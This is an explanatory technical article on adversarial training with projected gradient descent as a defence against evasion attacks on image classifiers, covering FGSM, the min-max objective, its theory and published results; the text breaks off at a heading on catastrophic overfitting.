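# Adversarial training with PGD examples as a defence against evasion attacks on neural networks

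## Evasion attacks and the first attempts to train against them

Adversarial training with PGD examples trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered the input to fool them. Each training step takes a batch of ordinary examples, alters each one slightly so that the current network does badly on it, and trains the network on the altered copies with their correct labels. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is the procedure that finds the alterations. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present form.

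Few defences against evasion attacks have lasted. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three classes that have proven resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (which takes the most common prediction under random noise) and formal verification (which proves properties of a network mathematically). All three reduce accuracy and require more computing time.

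In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the inputs to an already trained network, for example by putting a few pieces of tape on a stop sign to confuse a car's sign recogniser. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem with its own defences.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network uses x to compute a score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

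Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an example, usually the cross-entropy loss L(x, y), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label y. With the probabilities above, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives through a network, gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

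Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that the same algorithm can compute derivatives with respect to the input. This input gradient has one entry per pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, but an attacker can use the input gradient to adjust the pixels and raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed.

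### What the attacker knows and may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. To test a defence, researchers need a threat model, which specifies how large the change can be and what kind of adversary makes it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides a threat model into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without such assumptions, nobody could say which experiment would refute a claim of robustness.

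The goal is either any wrong answer (a non-targeted attack) or one chosen wrong answer (a targeted attack).

Attackers differ in how much they know about the target network. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A query-only attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) separates the case where the outputs include scores from the harder case where they are only labels. Even with this limited access, recent techniques often need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, uses full access to it to compute adversarial examples, and then submits them to the real target.

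Most research on defences assumes a white-box attacker. This gives the attacker more access than real attackers usually have, since companies rarely publish the weights of a system they want to protect. But *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. A defence that depends on secrecy is also at risk once attackers learn the secret.

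A perturbation budget, ε, usually defines the attacker's capability by capping the size of the change to the input. Size is commonly measured with either the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a small colour image with 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or every value by a little over two brightness steps.

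Three datasets recur throughout this literature, and each has a customary ℓ∞ budget.

| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale, 10 classes | 784 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 3,072 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs, 1,000 classes | About 150,000 at a common resolution | 4/255 (formerly up to 16/255) |

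Some papers count in brightness steps and write ε = 8 where others write 8/255. The figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the ones used by the *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which also uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. All these thresholds are meant to be small enough that no change within the budget alters the true label. MNIST allows a much larger budget because its pixels are nearly all black or white. But at 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker could turn any image a uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the digit.

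Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign that they had computed gradients. Pixel budgets are therefore more useful for measuring robustness than for describing real attacks. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations within such budgets necessary but not sufficient.

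### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute the strict figure for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard (in practice, intractable as size grows) even for networks with a single layer.

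Researchers usually measure a network's robustness by running an attack and counting the images the network still classifies correctly. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack then fools it on 40 of those 90. Its robust accuracy under that attack is 50%. A better attack might find adversarial examples for some of the remaining 50 images, so the measured figure is an upper bound, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a network seem more robust than it is. Since 2020, the usual remedy has been AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, which ranks networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in mid-2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

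### The discovery of adversarial examples

People were evading classifiers before deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently arrived at the modern approach, which treats the attack as an optimisation problem and solves it with gradients. One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, attacked support vector machines and small neural networks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013). For example, on a classifier that separated the digit 3 from other digits, their method altered an image of a 3 to push its score below zero while keeping it close to the original.

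The other group turned to the deep networks that had just begun to win image-recognition contests. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a wrong label t and looked for the nearest image x′ that the network would label t. In practice they minimised

c · ‖x − x′‖² + L(x′, t)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The first term penalises distance from the original, the second is small only when the network is confident in the wrong label, and adjusting the constant c balances the two. They solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. On ImageNet the results were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye, yet in one well-known set of pictures the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

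An image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or different training data, so the errors could not simply come from random flaws unique to each network. Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples. This helped somewhat, but each example needed its own L-BFGS search, which took so much computation that the experiments stayed small.

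### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Researchers first attributed the vulnerability of deep networks to adversarial examples to the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

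A linear classifier with two classes computes a score s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value, and predicts one class if s is positive and the other if it is negative. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker sets δᵢ to ε where wᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Each input value then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

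A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72, and with ε = 8/255 the score shifts by about 0.96, although no input moves by more than about 3% of its range. In a logistic classifier with score s, a shift of that size can take an image from s = 0.5 (a probability of 62%) to s = −0.46 (39%), which flips the prediction.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal absolute value, the typical shift is only about 0.017, roughly 1/55 of the worst-case shift. The gap widens as inputs are added, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root. A network that appears stable under random noise can therefore still fail against an attacker.

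Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a logistic classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on images perturbed in this way with ε = 0.25.

A deep network is not linear, but its designers build it largely from linear or nearly linear pieces, because such networks are easier to train. Close to a given image, one can approximate the loss by a linear function of the perturbation:

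L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

Here g is the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), and it plays the part that w played above. The same reasoning gives the perturbation that raises the approximate loss the most, δ = ε · sign(g), and hence the adversarial example

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient computation per image, whereas L-BFGS needed a long search. At ε = 0.25, FGSM examples fooled a maxout network (a deep network then among the best on MNIST) 89.4% of the time, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. In the paper's best-known illustration, a change of 0.007 per pixel made an ImageNet classifier mislabel a panda as a gibbon.

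The linear view also helps explain why attacks transfer. If the direction of the perturbation is what matters, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that fools one network should often fool another. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, the maxout network and a plain linear classifier chose the same wrong class for 84.6% of the adversarial examples that both got wrong.

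Mądry and colleagues later found, however, that some adversarial perturbations point partly against the gradient, and that the link between perturbation and gradient direction weakens as the budget grows. A linear approximation works well close to the image but less well at the edge of a large budget, so a single long step can miss the worst perturbation within that budget.

### Training on one-step examples

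FGSM made adversarial training cheap enough to use. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary training loss with an equal mixture of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

Goodfellow et al. recomputed the perturbation at every training step from the network's current weights. For logistic regression, the effect of the worst perturbation can be calculated exactly. If the labels are +1 and −1 and each input feature can change by at most ε, it lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on worst-case examples is therefore the same as ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every margin. There is no such formula for deep networks, so an example made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) only approximates the worst case.

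On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from the direction of the perturbations. Accuracy on clean digits also improved slightly. But the test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it did not show how well the network would resist an attack with more steps.

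Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the method to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They replaced half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial versions, aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They drew the perturbation budget ε at random for each image, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. They then tested the trained network against one-step attacks and iterative attacks, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The table gives the share of images classified correctly at ε = 8/255.

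| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Iterative, non-targeted | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The defence appeared to stop the one-step attack almost completely, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It gave almost no protection against the iterative attacks, and the defended network did slightly worse than the undefended one when those attacks were non-targeted. One-step attacks produce such a narrow range of examples that a network can learn to handle those and little else.

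Kurakin and colleagues then tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and lowered accuracy on clean images without making the networks robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. The following year, Mądry and colleagues made iterative training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have smaller images.

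## How PGD adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small on unaltered examples. Mądry and colleagues kept the average but replaced each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget. Training then has two parts, an attack that searches for this highest loss and a defence that adjusts the weights to reduce its average.

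### The min-max objective

Written out, the objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over the distribution of examples (x, y). The inner maximisation searches, with the weights fixed, for the perturbation that raises the loss the most, which is the task of a white-box, non-targeted attacker. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

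Suppose one setting of the weights gives a loss of 0.05 on a clean image and 4.0 under the worst perturbation in the allowed set S, while a second setting gives 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training favours the first because its clean loss is lower, but the min-max objective favours the second because its worst-case loss is lower. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the network gives the correct label a probability above 50%, so if the worst-case loss is 0.6, no perturbation in S changes the prediction, whichever attack produces it. Mądry and colleagues wanted this kind of guarantee, which depends on what the attacker may change and not on a list of known attacks. It holds only if 0.6 is the true maximum over S, and much of the later argument about the method concerns how close PGD comes to that maximum.

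Min-max problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. Two papers from 2015 had already applied a version to neural networks, but they treated the inner maximization as too hard to solve directly and took a single linear step instead. FGSM training fits the same scheme, since it replaces the loss inside the maximum with its linear approximation.

The objective has no separate term for clean images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally. A separate term isn't strictly necessary, because S includes δ = 0, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss. In practice, the network trains only on perturbed images.

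### The attack

PGD approaches the inner maximum in small steps. From the current image xᵗ, the next one is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attacker computes the input gradient at the current image and moves every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the image to the nearest point in the allowed set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original back to exactly ε away. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a pixel with a brightness of 250 can rise by only 5. The name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

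Taking the sign of the gradient discards its size, so every pixel moves by the same amount. Mądry and colleagues used the sign because it makes the step size easier to set. For an ℓ2 budget, they moved along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

The attack starts from a random point in the allowed set, not from the clean image. For example, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and α = 2, both in brightness steps, the random start might put a pixel 3 below its original value. The table shows the pixel's change from its original value over seven steps, first for a gradient that stays positive, then for a loss that peaks when the change is +4.

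| Case | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient stays positive | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Loss peaks at +4 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

If the gradient stays positive, the sixth step takes the pixel to +9 and the projection brings it back to +8, where it stays. If the loss peaks at +4, the pixel overshoots and then steps back and forth across the peak, never more than 1 away from it. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, so it would move the pixel to +8 in both cases. In a real image, the peak for one pixel also shifts as the other pixels change, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

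The steps must add up to at least 2ε, the width of the allowed range. For their 100-step tests at different budgets, Mądry and colleagues set α to 2.5ε/100, so that the attack could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. Their CIFAR-10 training attack fell slightly short, because its seven steps of 2 brightness levels added up to 14, while the range was 16 wide. A pixel that started at −8 could therefore get no further than +6.

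Steps that are too long cause trouble as well. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against 20-step attacks with step sizes from ε/8 to ε, and the most robust networks came from steps of ε/2 or ε/4. They also proposed a way to check whether an attack has finished climbing:

c = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (xᵗ − x)·g

Here g is the input gradient at the current image xᵗ, x is the original image, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The quantity c is the extra loss the attacker could gain inside the allowed set if the loss were linear. A pixel with gradient 0.5 that has moved +5 out of a possible +8 contributes 1.5, and contributes nothing once it reaches +8. When Wang and colleagues sorted adversarial examples by c, the network's accuracy was lowest on those with c near zero. But c is zero at the top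 of both high and low peaks in the loss, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### The training loop

The whole procedure, for an attack of K steps, runs as follows.

1. Initialise the network's weights at random.
2. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
3. Add to each image a random perturbation, drawn uniformly from the allowed set.
4. With the weights fixed, repeat K times: compute the input gradient, move each pixel value by α in the direction of its sign, and project back into the allowed set.
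5. Compute the loss on the resulting images with the original, correct labels, and take its gradient with respect to the weights.
6. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
7. Discard the perturbed images and return to step 2 until training ends.

As in FGSM training, each batch needs new perturbations computed against the current weights. Each weight update therefore requires K + 1 gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training, which makes 8 for the original CIFAR-10 network and 41 for the MNIST network. Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per image in each update. They saw no benefit in restarting within a batch, because training passes over the data many times and each image gets a new start on every pass.

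Nothing in the loop is specific to images. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) applies it to forecasting models that must handle missing data, treating the missing inputs as the perturbation.

### Why the weight gradient can treat the attack as fixed

Step 5 needs a justification. The quantity to reduce is the worst-case loss

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

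and the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so a change in θ may make some other δ the worst. The loop ignores this and computes the gradient as though the perturbation were part of the data.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is correct. Suppose that the allowed set is compact (closed and bounded, as a pixel budget is), that the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, and that exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

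∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A toy loss with a single weight shows why the gradient for a weight update can be computed with the worst perturbation held fixed. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −8 and 8. At θ = 3, the worst perturbation is δ = 3, and the loss is 4.5. If θ increases to 3.1 and δ stays at 3, the loss rises by 0.3 to 4.8. An attacker who responds to the new weight moves δ to 3.1, which raises the loss by only another 0.005, to 4.805. This extra increase is proportional to the square of the weight change, so it is negligible for very small steps.

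Neural networks don't meet all of these conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and many contain max-pooling units, which keep only the largest of several values. Both create kinks in the loss, where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks form a set of measure zero, so training will never land on one in practice.

A more serious difficulty is that PGD may find a local maximum rather than the global one. To address this, they imagined a weaker attacker, confined to a smaller set in which the local maximum is also the global one. The theorem then applies to that attacker, and the update lowers the loss at least at the adversarial example that PGD found. This is a much weaker result than the original objective requires. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) calls adversarial training a heuristic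 that has generally worked well, to which the theorem does not strictly apply. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) has since proved a version of the theorem for approximate maximisers, though still only for functions without kinks.

Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that dropped the condition that the maximiser be unique. It says that a step against a nonzero gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Their co-author Cevher gives a one-line counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, and let θ = 0. Every δ is then a maximiser, because every δ gives a loss of 0. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient with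 respect to θ is 1, so training lowers θ, say to −0.1. The loss at δ = 1 falls to −0.1, but the attacker can switch to δ = −1, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1. A smaller step makes the rise smaller but doesn't remove it.

The proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and relies on the inference that moving the opposite way lowers it. That inference fails here because the worst-case loss is |θ|, which rises in both directions from zero. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that, in practice, an update that makes the network less sensitive to one adversarial version of an input may make it more sensitive to others.

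Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties cause similar trouble for steps of ordinary size. With θ = 0.01 in the same example, δ = 1 is the only maximiser and the theorem holds, yet a step of 0.1 raises the worst-case loss from 0.01 to 0.09. Cevher's slides show that PGD runs from different starts on the same image end at perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses, so near-ties seem common.

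Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy that computes several adversarial examples per image and combines their gradients into a direction meant to lower the loss on all of them. Early in training on CIFAR-10, it made networks robust faster than PGD training did, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports this gain only for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales values within each batch). Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and existing theory could not explain why. The flaw in the corollary is real, but finding it has not yet led to a better way of training the usual networks.

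Proofs that the full loop converges rely on conditions that are even harder to meet. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* that finding even a local equilibrium of such a game is NP-hard in general. They proved that the gradient formula still holds when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, provided the inner problem satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which implies that the gradient vanishes only at a global maximum. However, their result applies to an attacker with no limit on the perturbation, so it does not cover PGD training, where the perturbation has a budget. Wang and colleagues proved convergence for a variant of PGD training by assuming that the loss is strongly concave within the budget, which would mean it has only one peak around each image.

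Mądry and colleagues offered no proof, but they measured the average loss on adversarial training examples and found that it fell consistently over tens of thousands of updates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This shows that the updates work against PGD, but not that the true worst-case loss fell too, because an attack only finds a lower bound on that loss, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). How close the measured loss is to the worst-case loss depends on how strong an attack PGD is.

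### The loss landscape and the first-order conjecture

The loss of a deep network, as a function of the input, has many local maxima, and PGD might stop at one well below the highest because it follows the gradient. Mądry and colleagues tested whether this happens by running PGD from many random starting points around the same image, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

In runs of 100 steps, the loss rose in much the same way from every start and soon levelled off. Repeating the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five test images per dataset gave tightly clustered final losses, with no extreme outliers. The final losses were far lower on the adversarially trained networks. For one CIFAR-10 image, the plotted losses reach into the tens on the ordinary network and stay around 0.2 to 0.3 on the trained one. At a loss of 0.3, the network still gives the correct label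 a probability of about 74%.

The runs did not all reach the same maximum. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees. Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. These results suggest that the loss has many separate maxima with nearly equal values, so it matters little which one PGD reaches.

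From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack, meaning every attack that relies on such gradients. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it. They considered first-order attacks a broad enough class to be useful, since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods.

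The evidence is suggestive, but it covers few images and a single search method. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. If one start in a million led to such a maximum, even 100,000 starts would miss it about 90% of the time. Since every run used PGD, the study measured how consistent PGD is but did not compare it with other attacks.

Tjeng and colleagues made such a comparison with an exact method. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU unit that a perturbation could switch on or off. Given enough time, a solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. They tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some of them trained on PGD examples, and across these the solver found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack. Robustness to first-order attacks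 is evidently weaker than robustness to all attacks, though this does not refute the conjecture, because the solver is not a first-order attack.

Mądry and colleagues later reported a clearer failure of PGD on their own MNIST network. When they measured perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, PGD found almost no adversarial examples even at large budgets, but an attack that used no gradients showed that the network was much less robust. They suspected that the network was masking its gradients. PGD has been more reliable within the ℓ∞ budget used in training. In the public *MNIST challenge* (2017), 100-step PGD with 50 restarts left the released network at 89.62% accuracy, and the best entry by 2021 lowered it only to 88.00%.

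A high loss also does not always mean a wrong prediction. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 20% and each of nine wrong classes about 9%. The loss is 1.61, but the prediction is still correct. Another perturbation gives the correct class 45% and a single wrong class 55%. The loss is only 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, which does not cause an error. Cevher explains that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so minimising it limits the error, but maximising it does not guarantee a wrong prediction. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed giving the trainer and the attacker different objectives, with the attacker directly increasing the logit of a wrong class relative to that of the correct one.

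### The original results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, using ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. With ordinary training, the same architecture had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. The table shows the PGD-trained network's accuracy, first under white-box attacks, then under transfer attacks computed on an independently trained copy or a different architecture. The "logit-gap" attacks use PGD on the difference between the correct and incorrect logits, a loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced.

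| Attack on the MNIST network | White-box | From a copy | From another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | – | – |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | 95.7% | – |
| Targeted PGD, 40 steps | 92.7% | – | – |
| Logit-gap, 40 steps | 94.0% | 97.0% | – |

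Adding restarts lowered the network's accuracy under attack more than adding steps did. Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered it by 1.4 percentage points, while going from 1 to 20 restarts lowered it by 2.8. On a test set of 10,000 images, that 2.8-point drop is about 280 images on which a single 40-step run failed and at least one of twenty succeeded. The local maxima of the loss may have similar values, but where the network is close to a mistake, a small difference between them decides whether the attack succeeds. A test with a single start would have overstated the network's robustness.

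The CIFAR-10 experiments used a residual network (a deep network with shortcut connections between layers) in two widths, standard and ten times wider. Adversarial training used seven PGD steps of size 2 at ε = 8. The results below are for the wide network under white-box attacks, with one row per training method.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
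| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD-7 examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, but it misclassified every PGD example. Kurakin and colleagues had called the higher accuracy on FGSM examples label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. PGD training avoided this failure. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points when the attack was extended from the 7 steps used in training to 20. Its accuracy against a 30-step logit-gap attack was 46.8%, slightly higher than against 20-step PGD.

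The PGD-trained network correctly classified about 87% of clean test images and about 46% under the 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues called its robustness significant "but still far from satisfactory" and hoped that larger networks would improve it.

The shortfall arose even though the wide network fit its training data closely. By the end of training, its average loss on adversarial versions of the training images was 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label. The min-max objective averages over all images the network might meet, but training can only average over the available images. On CIFAR-10, robustness to attacks on training images carried over poorly to test images.

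Transfer attacks were weaker, and their success depended on how the attacker trained the substitute network. The next table shows the accuracy of three wide CIFAR-10 networks on PGD-7 examples that Mądry and colleagues computed on a separately trained wide network.

| Network under attack | Examples from an ordinary network | Examples from a PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 79.7% |
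| FGSM-trained | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| PGD-trained | 86.0% | 64.2% |

Adversarial examples made using an ordinary network fooled another ordinary network every time, but they lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by little more than one percentage point from its accuracy on clean inputs. An attacker without access to a PGD-trained network does best by training a substitute in the same way. The target was 64.2% accurate against this attack, compared with 50.0% when the attacker could use the target's gradients.

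## The number of attack steps used in training

Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. These steps account for nearly all the extra computation in adversarial training, so many researchers have looked for the fewest steps that still make a network robust.

### What each step costs

Training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training, because each weight update needs K + 1 gradient computations, each a forward and a backward pass. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported that a wide CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with 7 steps, about seven times as long. On ImageNet, two groups that trained on multi-step examples used 53 and 128 GPUs.

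Training time grows almost linearly with the number of attack steps, K. In *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), each pass over the data with an 18-layer network took 54 seconds with 5 steps and 270 seconds with 40, or about 6 seconds for every extra step. Using a single step is attractive because it saves so much time. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020), ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for adversarial training with one step and 9.1 hours with seven.

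### How one-step training fails

Suppose that the loss along the FGSM direction differs from its clean value by

loss(δ) = δ(6 − δ)

where δ is the size of the perturbation in brightness steps and the budget is ε = 8. At the clean image the slope is 6, so FGSM expects the loss to rise and jumps straight to δ = 8. There the loss is 8 × (−2) = −16, well below the clean value of 0. PGD with a step size of 2 moves to δ = 2, where the loss is 8, and then to δ = 4, where it is again 8. The slope is now negative, so PGD turns back and alternates between these two points. The true maximum is 9, at δ = 3.

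Training on FGSM examples can produce such a curve because it penalises the loss only at δ = 8. The network can lower the loss there by becoming robust over the whole range, or by lowering the far end of the curve and leaving a hump in the middle. In the second case FGSM fails against the network, but any attack that stops at the hump succeeds.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measured a curve of this kind in *SORA*. They tested a network whose FGSM training at 8/255 had gone wrong, using FGSM perturbations of other sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. In such networks, many FGSM examples have a lower loss than the clean images they came from, as δ = 8 does on the toy curve.

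Label leaking is a simpler shortcut, in which a network infers the correct label from the FGSM perturbation. For a linear classifier with labels y = +1 and −1, the perturbation is −y · ε · sign(w), so all images of one class receive the same pattern and all images of the other receive its negative. A network that detects the pattern can classify the image without using the object in it.

Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared when they used iterative attacks, whose perturbations are less predictable, or one-step attacks that did not use the correct label. This was one reason they aimed their training examples at the least likely class. But the network they trained this way still had almost no protection against iterative attacks.

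*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) attributed the remaining failure to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. One-step training had made the loss surface sharply curved near the training images, so the gradient at a clean image was a poor guide to the loss further away. Two tests revealed the problem. One-step examples computed on a different network fooled the trained network more often than examples computed from its own gradients, which should have been more effective. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient also made the one-step attack much stronger, because it moved the image out of the sharply curved region.

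The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which misclassified every PGD example, is an extreme case of the same failure.

### Catastrophic overfitting

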